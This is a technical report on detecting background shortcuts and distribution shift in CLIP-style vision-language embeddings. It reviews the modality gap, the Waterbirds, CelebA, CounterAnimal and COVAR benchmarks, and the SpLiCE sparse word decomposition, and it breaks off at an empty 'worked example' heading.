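# Detecting spurious correlations and distribution shift in vision-language model embeddings

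## Shortcuts, distribution shift and the embeddings of CLIP-style models

Image classifiers often learn to recognise an object partly by its surroundings. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* with a neural network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Their dataset, Waterbirds, places cut-out birds on water or land scenes, and 95% of the training birds appear on the background that matches their type. The network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had classified every training image correctly, including the rare combinations, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

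Such failures are easier to investigate when the classifier is built on a model that represents images and words in the same space. An auditor can then directly compare the classifier's internals with the word "water". CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known model of this kind.

### Contrastive training, zero-shot classification and the linear probe

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, the *embedding*, and both kinds of vector have the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 in their case), scales all embeddings to length 1, and compares every image with every caption. For vectors of length 1 the dot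 product equals the cosine of the angle between them, hence the name *cosine similarity*: 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle. With $z_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $t_j$ for that of caption $j$, the image half of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(z_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}.$$

The text half of the loss swaps the roles of images and captions. Lowering the loss pulls the $N$ true pairs together and pushes the $N^2-N$ false pairs apart, which is called *contrastive training*. The temperature $\tau$ ended up at 1/100, so small differences in cosine similarity have a large effect. SigLIP, a later family of models from Google, scores each pair separately as a match or a mismatch, but its embedding space works in much the same way.

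This loss does not distinguish an object from its setting. If a caption mentions a lake, encoding the lake in the image embedding makes that caption easier to pick out of 32,768 captions, so training favours encoding it.

*Zero-shot classification* uses the shared space without further training. It embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" for each class and assigns the image to the class whose phrase embedding is most similar to the image's. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. A *linear probe* keeps the encoder fixed and uses labelled images to learn a matrix $W$ with one weight vector $w_k$ per class. The class scores for an image are $Wz$, so class $k$ gets $w_k\cdot z$. Radford and colleagues point out that the zero-shot classifier is also linear, with text embeddings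 as its weights instead of weights learned from labelled images.

That difference can decide the answer. Take an invented space with three coordinates that happen to have clear meanings (real embeddings have hundreds, and a single one rarely means anything by itself), and a photograph of a landbird in front of water:

| Vector | Waterbird's body | Landbird's body | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image embedding $z$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
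| Text: "a photo of a waterbird" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Text: "a photo of a landbird" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probe weights, waterbird | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probe weights, landbird | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Zero-shot classification correctly scores landbird above waterbird, 0.60 to 0.48. After division by $\tau$ the scores are 12 apart, which puts the probability of landbird close to 1. The probe incorrectly scores waterbird above landbird, 0.8 to 0.6, even though it uses the same embedding, which contains enough information for the correct answer. The zero-shot classifier is also affected by the background, since its entire 0.48 for waterbird comes from the water, but this is too little to change its decision.

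### The modality gap

In real models, images and texts do not mix as freely as in this table. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 image–caption pairs with CLIP and found the two kinds of embedding in separate regions. They defined the *modality gap* as the difference between the two centres,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i t_i ,$$

and measured its length as 0.82, which is large for vectors of length 1. Each encoder fills only a narrow cone of the space. Two randomly chosen images have an average cosine of 0.47 under CLIP's vision transformer, where vectors spread evenly over the sphere would average zero. The cones exist before any training, since every random initialisation produces its own, and contrastive training then fails to merge them.

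The cause of the modality gap is still under discussion. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) offers a proof that, under certain assumptions, initialisation and the dynamics of the loss together produce the gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), published a few months later, says that a mechanistic understanding is still lacking. An auditor can mostly leave the cause unresolved, but has to account for how the gap affects measurement.

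One consequence is that similarities within a modality and similarities between modalities fall in different ranges. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, found that cosines between two images, or between two captions, cluster at positive values, while those between an image and a caption are closer to zero. A cosine that is low for two images may therefore be high for an image and a caption.

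The other consequence is a bias between words. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, report that a single direction $v$ accounts for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text centres, across several CLIP and SigLIP encoders. Write $\beta_z$ and $\beta_t$ for the coordinates of an image and a text along $v$, and $z_\perp$, $t_\perp$ for what remains. Then

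$$z\cdot t = z_\perp\cdot t_\perp + \beta_z\beta_t .$$

Let $b$ be the average of $\beta_z$ over images. Every word's score then includes a fixed offset $b\,\beta_t$ that does not depend on the image. If $b=0.5$, and "water" and "forest" sit at $-0.30$ and $-0.38$ along $v$ (invented values), the offset gives "water" a 0.04 advantage over "forest" on every image, even images of deserts. Ranking many words for one image is therefore risky. Ranking many images for one word is safer, because the offset is the same for every image.

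Removing the gap can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the method. When Sharma and Saxena subtracted the average image offset along $v$, 27% of zero-shot predictions changed and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. The change made 7.8% of images go from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. Subtracting the full mean of each modality instead, then rescaling to length 1, raised accuracy by about 2.5 points. According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), the difference in means explains most of the gap but not the whole mismatch between the two distributions. Mean-centring is a sensible default before comparing images with words, although it does not make image and text vectors interchangeable. Bhalla and colleagues apply it before they describe an image as a sum of word vectors.

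### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and groups

Researchers use "spurious correlation", "shortcut", "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour" loosely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, distinguishes the first two. A correlation between the label and a feature is *spurious* if the feature is not relevant to solving the task as intended, however strong the correlation is. It becomes a *shortcut* only when a model bases its decisions on it. Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task, so water is spurious for naming a bird but relevant for naming its habitat.

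Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water. Others come from data collection, as when one photographer signed all the waterbird pictures. The signature stops predicting the label reliably as soon as another photographer contributes pictures, but a water background still predicts it for most birds.

To see whether a shortcut does damage, one divides the images into *groups*, each with one class and one value of the spurious concept. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over these groups, $\min_g A_g$. Here are invented results for 1,000 test images, in proportions close to those of the Waterbirds training set:

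| Group | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 730 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 80% |
| Waterbird on water | 220 | 96% |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 40% |

The average accuracy is 97.0% and the worst-group accuracy is 40%. Weighting all four groups equally would lower the average to 78.8%, so it matters which average a study reports. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training data to get their average of 97.3%.

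Worst-group accuracy figures for CLIP also vary widely. For zero-shot classification on Waterbirds, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, report 35.2% with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report 51.3% with a smaller CLIP encoder trained on other data, and 50.9% with SigLIP 2. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports 70.1% for the lowest of the four groups, waterbirds on land. Each figure applies only to one encoder with one set of class descriptions, so it's a mistake to quote it as a property of CLIP in general.

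### Data, encoder or classifier

"This model has a background problem" can mean that the background correlates with the label in the data, that the encoder has learned this correlation, or that the classifier uses it. Each claim needs different evidence, and establishing one does not establish the others.

Once each image is labelled with the concepts in it, finding correlations in the data only requires counting. Bhalla and colleagues found that "woman" and "swimwear" are correlated in CIFAR100, a dataset of small labelled images, because many of its pictures of women show them in swimwear. A classifier trained on CIFAR100 may or may not have learned this correlation.

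Whether an encoder records the background is a separate question from whether it ties the background to a class. Zaazou and Thomas tested the first with 300,000 composites of an object and a scene. They compared each composite's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of its two parts, and found an average cosine of 0.82 for a CLIP encoder and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, against 0.66 for DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. The cone effect explains some of this similarity. If any two images had a cosine of 0.47, the figure Liang and colleagues give, a composite would score about 0.55 even against the sum of two unrelated images. The CLIP result is well above that, so the embedding seems to include the background, roughly as an added vector. Recording the background is not a fault in itself, since someone may want to classify habitats.

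In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) tested whether CLIP associates backgrounds with particular classes. The phrase "a photo of a camel" had high similarity to desert images without camels, and "a photo of a cow" to pasture images without cows. "A photo of a dog" showed no comparable preference between forest and desert. These tests compare one phrase across many images, which is safer than comparing different phrases for one image. Dai and Joshi also erased the backgrounds from Waterbirds images. With three different encoders, zero-shot accuracy rose for both rare groups and fell for waterbirds on water. A zero-shot classifier is not trained on Waterbirds, so its dependence on water must come from CLIP's own training. However, part of the change in accuracy could be because birds on blank backgrounds are unusual images.

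A trained probe can ignore a correlation that is present in the embeddings. Dai and Joshi trained probes on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, for 29 attributes that correlate with gender, and gave the rare groups extra weight. Most of these probes exceeded 75% accuracy even on their worst group. An ordinary probe lacks the protection of this weighting. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP with text prompts resists spurious correlations better than linear classifiers trained on its image embeddings, though it does worse on ambiguous words and on text written in the image. This result can be consistent with Dai and Joshi's recommendation of images over text. Text weights reflect patterns in web captions and probe weights reflect patterns in the probe's training set, so which is worse depends on the two datasets.

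Tracing a learned shortcut to its source is harder. Păduraru and colleagues found that a CLIP classifier trained on ImageNet labels a peafowl "fire truck" when firemen stand next to it. Networks trained on ImageNet without CLIP also made fewer correct predictions on the same pictures, which suggests that the shortcut comes more from ImageNet than from the encoder. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that formally separating the two sources remains an open problem.

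### Which distribution shifts turn a shortcut into errors

A shortcut can go unnoticed as long as new data resemble the training data. *Distribution shift* is any difference between $p$, the distribution of images $x$ and labels $y$ in the training data, and $q$, their distribution in the new data. In the last row of the table, $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$, and $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ are the group's shares of $p$ and $q$.

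| Shift | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)\neq q(x)$, $\;p(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x)$ | A new camera takes darker pictures |
| Label shift | $p(y)\neq q(y)$, $\;p(x\mid y)=q(x\mid y)$ | Waterbirds become more common |
| Concept shift | $p(y\mid x)\neq q(y\mid x)$ | Biologists reclassify a species |
| Subpopulation shift | $p=\sum_g\alpha_gP_g$, $\;q=\sum_g\beta_gP_g$, $\;\alpha\neq\beta$ | More waterbirds turn up on land |

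The categories overlap. A subpopulation shift exposes a shortcut when it changes the mix of backgrounds *within* a class. Accuracy after a subpopulation shift is $\sum_g\beta_gA_g$, which we can calculate using the invented accuracies above. If waterbirds rise from 23% to 50% of the images while each class keeps its old backgrounds, the shift is pure label shift, and accuracy falls from 97.0% to 95.8%. If the classes instead keep their old shares but half of each class appears on land and half on water, accuracy falls to 84.6%. Worst-group accuracy, here 40%, is a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of these groups, as long as the images within each group stay the same.

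Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, show where the error enters. They split an image into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, here the bird, and attributes $a$, here the background, and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The middle factor carries the spurious correlation. In the invented data, 96% of waterbirds but 26% of all birds are on water, so the factor for "waterbird" given a water background is about 3.7. If a bird on water is so blurred that its body gives no information, this factor raises the probability of "waterbird" from 23% to 85%. The trained classifier still applies 3.7 once backgrounds are balanced, when the correct factor is 1.

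When the picture is sharp, the bird alone determines the label, so the factor is 1 from the start and an ideal classifier would ignore the water. Trained networks often use the water anyway. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists several reasons, including that the shortcut may be easier to learn than the intended features and that large networks can memorise the few training images that contradict it.

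The other shifts are less closely related to shortcuts. Covariate shift hurts a shortcut classifier if it removes or alters the cue, as when darkness hides the water. Concept shift causes errors in any classifier that keeps the old labels, whether or not it uses a shortcut.

An ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training data, involves none of these shifts and is poorly suited to detecting shortcuts. In the invented example, the classifier makes about 30 mistakes on 1,000 images, and only six of those mistakes involve waterbirds on land. The test set has only ten images of waterbirds on land, too few to measure the classifier's 40% accuracy on them precisely. Sagawa and colleagues therefore balanced the backgrounds within each class of their test set, which they could do only because they had made the images themselves.

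## Test datasets with a known shortcut: Waterbirds, CelebA and their successors

In this report, a *detector* is a method that searches a classifier or its data for shortcuts and returns a list of suspected concepts. Suppose a detector returns "beach", "sunset" and "fishing boat" for a classifier of holiday photographs. Nobody can check this list without knowing which concepts the classifier uses. Researchers therefore test detectors on datasets where they know the shortcut because someone planted it or annotators labelled it. A good detector should put the known concept near the top of its list.

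A classifier won't necessarily use a correlation that was deliberately built into a dataset. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) built a dataset of animals and plants in which the class correlates with the continent, Asia or Europe. A linear classifier on pretrained features did no better than chance at telling the continents apart, so the continent was unlikely to serve as a shortcut. A detector that reports no shortcut on this dataset is therefore correct. A fair test of a detector needs both a correlation in the data and a measured drop in the classifier's accuracy on examples where the correlation doesn't hold.

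### The construction of Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with a pixel-level outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and terns) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a scene photograph from the Places dataset. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes. The land scenes are all forests, either bamboo or broadleaf.

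The released dataset contains these groups:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Only the training set links the background to the class. The balanced test set has 642 images of waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 60% on them has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A test set of the same size with the training proportions would contain about 64 such images, and the margin would be about 12 points.

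The balanced validation set is less realistic. As Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge, an auditor would normally set aside a random part of the training data, which would contain about 13 waterbirds on land instead of 133. This matters for detectors that learn from a classifier's mistakes, because they need counterexamples to the shortcut. Păduraru and colleagues point out that Waterbirds and CelebA supply them but most real datasets do not. A good result on Waterbirds may therefore overstate how well such a detector works elsewhere.

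### Hair colour and gender in CelebA

CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes. In the usual task, the classifier distinguishes blond hair from dark hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. The photographs are unedited, so the correlation occurs naturally in the data. The training set has 71,629 dark-haired women, 66,874 dark-haired men, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on it reached an average accuracy of 94.8%, but only 41.1% on blond men. The figure for blond men has a margin of error of about 7 points because the test set contains only 180 of them.

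The correlation between gender and hair color in CelebA is lopsided, unlike the one in Waterbirds. Only 2% of the men are blond, so "man" is strong evidence for dark hair, but 24% of the women are blond, so "woman" is only weak evidence for blond hair. A classifier given only gender would be most accurate if it always predicted "dark". A detector should therefore find "man" as a shortcut for dark hair more easily than "woman" as a shortcut for blond hair.

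Bell and colleagues argue on ethical grounds that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because it relies on binary gender labels that annotators assigned from photographs. Developers of detectors have continued to use it.

### Many test cases from one dataset

Waterbirds and CelebA each test a detector at one strength of correlation. Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues (2025), in *CUBIC*, which introduces a detector that reads the weights of a linear probe, obtained many strengths by discarding images. For a class $k$ and a concept $C$, write $N$ for the number of images of each kind. They control the ratio

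$$\theta=\frac{N(k,\ \text{no } C)+N(\text{not } k,\ C)}{N(k,\ C)+N(\text{not } k,\ \text{no } C)},$$

which compares the images that break the correlation with those that follow it. At $\theta=0$ there are no counterexamples, and at $\theta=1$ there are as many counterexamples as other images. The original Waterbirds training set has $\theta=240/4555\approx0.05$. Its three splits together contain 3,736 counterexamples and 8,052 other images, so one can restore that strength in the pooled data by keeping only about 400 of the counterexamples.

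Méndez and colleagues used six values of $\theta$ from 0 to 0.4. They linked water to waterbirds in one series and to landbirds in another, which gave 12 datasets. They made over 4,000 more by pairing up 20 of CelebA's attributes. They drew the training, validation and test sets after discarding images, so the test sets also contain the correlation, as an auditor's test set usually would.

They then trained a linear probe on each dataset, using embeddings from CLIP's ViT-B/32, a small encoder that reads an image in patches of 32 by 32 pixels. To measure how much each probe really used the background, they averaged its effect over the two classes. With $A$ for the accuracy on a group,

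$$\Delta=\tfrac12\big[(A_{\text{waterbird, water}}-A_{\text{waterbird, land}})+(A_{\text{landbird, land}}-A_{\text{landbird, water}})\big].$$

For the series that links water to waterbirds, with a balanced dataset added for comparison, the results were:

| $\theta$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta$, in points | 74.1 | 49.3 | 53.3 | 42.7 | 37.8 | 20.6 | 2.1 |

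The encoder is the same throughout, so the rise from 2 to 74 points must come from the probe's training data. As a rough comparison, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* reports that CLIP's zero-shot classifier recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. $\Delta$ is therefore 13.4 points, about a quarter of the effect in a probe trained at the original strength.

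A series like this can test whether a detector's score rises as the classifier relies more on the shortcut, and whether it stays low when the shortcut is absent. But the results are noisy. The probe used the background more at $\theta=0.1$ than at 0.05, the opposite of what was expected, which Méndez and colleagues attribute to factors such as randomness in training and variations in the data. The CelebA datasets also reuse the same photographs, so 4,000 datasets provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent tests would.

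The ratio $\theta$ can also be a poor measure of how much a correlation harms accuracy. In CelebA's hair-colour task it is about 0.81, which suggests almost no correlation, yet accuracy on blond men fell to 41.1%. This happens because $\theta$ combines the two classes. Nearly all the blond people are women, but the dark-haired class is far larger and almost evenly split between men and women, so it largely determines the ratio.

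### CounterAnimal and the objection to it

Waterbirds contains a shortcut that its makers planted for a classifier to learn. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, wanted to test for shortcuts that CLIP had already learned from the web, using natural photographs. They built CounterAnimal in four steps:

1. They collected the latest 300–800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share observations of wildlife.
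2. They removed mislabelled, damaged and cluttered pictures by hand.
3. They labelled each background with one of 14 terms, such as "snow", "grass" or "sky".
4. They ran a zero-shot CLIP classifier with 1,000 possible answers and kept the animals whose accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

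The resulting dataset contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The CLIP model used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. All 21 CLIP models in the main comparison were less accurate on the hard photographs, by 9 to 30 percentage points. The drop was smaller for larger models and for models trained on carefully filtered data, but more training data alone did not reliably reduce it.

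The model that Wang and colleagues used to choose the groups lost the most, 30.2 points. This is partly a selection effect. If one picks the best and worst of several backgrounds by one model's accuracy, chance differences widen the gap for that model. Wang and colleagues therefore exclude its architecture and its training dataset when they study the effect of scale. They also found that models trained on ImageNet lost less than CLIP models, but this comparison isn't neutral. They deliberately selected the photographs for CLIP's failures because earlier test sets had targeted the failures of ImageNet models.

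A more basic problem is that natural photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) observes that animals in the hard group are often so well camouflaged that even people struggle to find them, while many in the easy group appear against a white background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise argues that reliance on the background can't fully explain the gaps.

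Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to measure how much of the gap between easy and hard photographs the background explains. They masked regions of each image to find which parts supported CLIP's answer, and called an error background-driven if the support lay mainly outside the animal. CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. They attributed 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% of those in the hard group to the background. That amounts to 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group, so background-driven errors explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most of the errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

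This is good evidence that CounterAnimal's accuracy gap is an unreliable measure of background reliance, but the 1.4 points are probably an underestimate. Suppose snow raises the score for "polar bear". A polar bear on grass loses this support, and CLIP may choose "brown bear" based on the animal's shape alone. Because the bear itself then supports the wrong answer, the method would count the error as a confusion between similar animals, even though the missing snow caused it. CLIP does sometimes use the background to get answers right. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, it recognises a water ouzel by the surrounding water.

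Researchers still use CounterAnimal despite the objection. *SwordBench* (2026) takes the accuracy drop as a sign that CLIP relies partly on the background. Zaazou and Thomas use the photographs in a way that depends less on this assumption. They train classifiers to tell two similar animals apart, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, with each animal on only one kind of background, and then test the classifiers mostly on photographs with the backgrounds swapped. They know the correlation in the training data because they created it, but camouflage can still lower accuracy on the swapped photographs.

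### Changing the background and keeping the object

Agarwal and colleagues made a benchmark, COVAR, to separate the background from everything else. They took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. This gave 33,000 images. They then made 11 further versions of each, with changes such as the object's size, the viewpoint or the crop, for a total of 396,000 images.

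Changing only the background lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs. The class list in *Concept Regions Matter* shows little or no loss for chimpanzees and warplanes, but losses of more than 50 points for alligator lizards and slugs.

Only 15.6% of the errors on these images counted as background-driven under the masking measure. Since the model got 47.8% of the images wrong, such errors affected about 7.5% of all images, far less than the 23.8-point fall in accuracy. Either the measure misses many errors caused by a change of background, as in the polar bear example, or the editing made the objects harder to recognise. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* reports that human raters gave the edited images 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, so serious damage is unlikely. A better control would be to have the editing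 model redraw each object in its original setting and measure how far accuracy falls.

Across 18 CLIP and SigLIP models, accuracy on the new backgrounds ranged from 47.9% to 65.2%. Resizing the object was the most harmful of the further changes. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, it reduced accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0% and raised the background-driven share of errors from 15.6% to 33.9%. Patch size also seems to matter. For two encoders trained on the same data, the background-driven share of errors in this test was 50.7% with 32-pixel patches and 30.5% with 16-pixel patches. Background shortcuts are therefore probably more common where objects are small in the frame.

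Pasting objects onto backgrounds takes fewer resources than generating images. *Corner Cases* (2025) describes a dataset of nine dog breeds and a box turtle pasted onto backgrounds from classes that models recognise largely by their setting, such as volleyball, canoe and geyser. Each animal always appears on the same class of background, so an auditor has a specific wrong answer to look for, unlike with randomly chosen backgrounds.

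### Weaknesses of Waterbirds

Some of the labels in Waterbirds are wrong. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, so the 1,379 waterbirds in the training and validation sets must come from 46 species. But the kinds of bird that Sagawa and colleagues list as waterbirds cover only 43 species in CUB. The other three are the eastern towhee, western meadowlark and western wood pewee, which are all land birds. A text search for "tern" probably caused the errors, because it also matches "eastern" and "western".

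About 6.5% of the birds labelled as waterbirds in Waterbirds are landbirds, including roughly 42 of the 642 test images in the group "waterbird on land". A zero-shot classifier that recognised every bird correctly would therefore score only about 93% on this group. A classifier trained on the dataset can score higher because it can learn the wrong labels.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version of Waterbirds. When the mix of species within the rare groups changed, most existing training methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so a classifier's performance on that group depends on which species they include. A classifier may therefore do worse on other waterbirds on land than its worst-group accuracy on the standard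 test set.

The Waterbirds images are also artificial. A cut-out gull in front of bamboo has sharp edges and the wrong lighting, and real photographs rarely separate so cleanly into an object and a setting. The four scene types are easy to name, which helps any detector that relies on words, so success on Waterbirds is weak evidence that a detector can find shortcuts that are hard to name, such as camera angle or lighting style.

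Finally, the dataset has only one known shortcut. If a detector also reports "flying" or "yellow", we can't tell from the labels whether it has made a mistake or found something real. The test becomes trivial if the detector only has to choose between the two backgrounds. Both methods that Méndez and colleagues compared scored 100% in that setting, but only 31% and 27% on CelebA, which had many more candidates.

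### What the datasets measure

Results on one of these datasets often fail to carry over to another. Bell and colleagues compared 22 methods for training classifiers that resist shortcuts, and found that the best method on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++, another popular benchmark. They propose that a valid benchmark should meet three conditions:

- Ordinary training produces large differences in accuracy between groups.
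- Different methods get different scores.
- The benchmark ranks methods much as other benchmarks do where the spurious correlation makes the task similarly difficult.

To measure that difficulty they compare two models on the worst group, one trained normally and one trained with extra weight on small groups:

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group}\mid\text{ordinary model})}.$$

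A high $K$ means that the correlation is a large part of what makes the task hard. CelebA scores 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32 and NICO++ −0.47. This may explain the disagreement, because NICO++ seems to be hard for reasons other than a spurious correlation.

Waterbirds meets all three conditions and ties for the top score on the third with Citybirds, a copy that Bell and colleagues made by replacing the backgrounds with urban and rural scenes. Agreement with this near-copy may have raised Waterbirds' score. Their study ranks training methods, so it offers only indirect evidence about how well Waterbirds ranks detectors.

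The value of $K$ depends on the model as well as the dataset, and Bell and colleagues calculated it for ResNet-50, an ordinary image network. Waterbirds may not work as a test for every encoder. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) wanted to test whether deleting certain concepts would remove the Waterbirds shortcut from a probe. They abandoned the test because their encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained for image classification) "do not seem to catch the spurious correlation in the first place". They give no accuracy figures or explanation.

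Probes on CLIP, by contrast, clearly learn the correlation, as the 49-point effect at $\theta=0.05$ shows. The discrepancy may come from the encoders, because a probe can rely less on the background if the encoder makes the birds themselves easy to tell apart. It could also come from differences in training. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training their network after one pass through the data, its worst-group accuracy was 6.7% instead of 60.0%. Méndez and colleagues stopped training their probes early, which may have increased the probes' reliance on the background.

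The choice of accuracy measure could matter too. Dhimoila and colleagues describe their test in terms of overall accuracy and do not mention worst-group accuracy. Waterbirds on land make up 11% of the standard test set, so a 20-point drop in accuracy on that group lowers overall accuracy by only 2.2 points, which is easy to miss. Their remark is too brief to establish that DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP are immune to the shortcut, but it is a good reason to measure a probe's accuracy on all four groups before using Waterbirds to test a detector. If the four accuracies are nearly equal, the probe has no background shortcut to detect, so a detector that reports one is wrong.

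## Writing an image embedding as a short list of words

After choosing a dataset, an auditor needs to know which concepts its embeddings contain. Comparing each image with thousands of words and keeping those with the highest cosine similarity works badly, because the modality gap favours some words on every image and near-synonyms crowd out other concepts. A photo of a gull at sea might return "seagull", "gull" and "seabird" long before "ocean". *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem, which arose when naming directions inside CLIP's attention layers. If the vocabulary has no phrase for a red apple, the closest match is either "apple" or "red", which captures only part of the concept.

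SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, instead looks for a few words whose embeddings add up to the image embedding. Once "gull" has accounted for the bird, "seabird" adds little to the sum, while "ocean" adds a lot. For each image, the method produces a short list of words, each with a *concept weight*. It needs no training or concept labels.

### Vocabulary, centring and objective

The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image–caption pairs from the web. Because the list is so general, the auditor doesn't have to guess the shortcut in advance. The source of the words seems to matter little. When Bhalla and colleagues took 10,000 words from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they got almost the same results on CIFAR100. Halving the vocabulary to 5,000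 words left the cosine similarity unchanged but lowered zero-shot accuracy.

SpLiCE mean-centres image and word embeddings before comparing them, which lowered the average cosine similarity between two COCO images from about 0.3 to about zero. To check that the subtraction doesn't discard content, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image embedding. They got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which describe photographs in general. The result was this generic because they estimated the average on COCO, whose images are varied. In a dataset where nearly every picture shows snow, the average would include snow, and subtracting it would hide that concept. An auditor should therefore estimate the average from a broad collection and not from the dataset under investigation.

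Let $z$ be the centred image embedding and let the columns of $C$ be the centred word embeddings. Ideally one would find the smallest set of words whose weighted sum has a cosine of at least $1-\epsilon$ with $z$. That would mean searching through an enormous number of combinations, so SpLiCE solves an easier problem, a form of the *lasso*:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

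The first term measures how far the weighted sum is from the image. The second penalizes the total weight, which makes many weights exactly zero. A penalty of around 0.2 typically left 15–30 words per image. Adding the average image to $Cw$ and rescaling the result to length 1 turns the list back into an embedding.

The list needs to be short because people can't take in thousands of words. A penalty is also needed to choose among the possible lists. The embeddings here have 512 coordinates and the vocabulary has 15,000 entries, so without a penalty there would generally be infinitely many ways to write the same image embedding as a sum of words. The penalty favours those that use few words.

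The weights are non-negative because a negative weight is hard to interpret. CLIP does not place opposites in opposite directions, so "minus 0.2 old" can't be read as "new". For 71 pairs of a word and its antonym, Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it, where true opposites would score −1. A word and the same word preceded by "not" scored 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after. Because the weights can't be negative, SpLiCE cannot represent an absence directly. If a classifier recognises landbirds by the lack of water, the only sign is a lower weight for "water" in landbirds than in waterbirds.

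Greedy algorithms are an alternative to the lasso. Gentile and colleagues describe the standard one, which picks the word that best matches the unexplained part of the vector, refits the weights of all the words chosen so far, and repeats. They modify it to favour words that resemble those already on the list, which gives more coherent descriptions of a single direction. This could be a drawback for finding shortcuts in whole images, since after "gull" the modified algorithm would favour more bird words over "ocean".

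### A worked example

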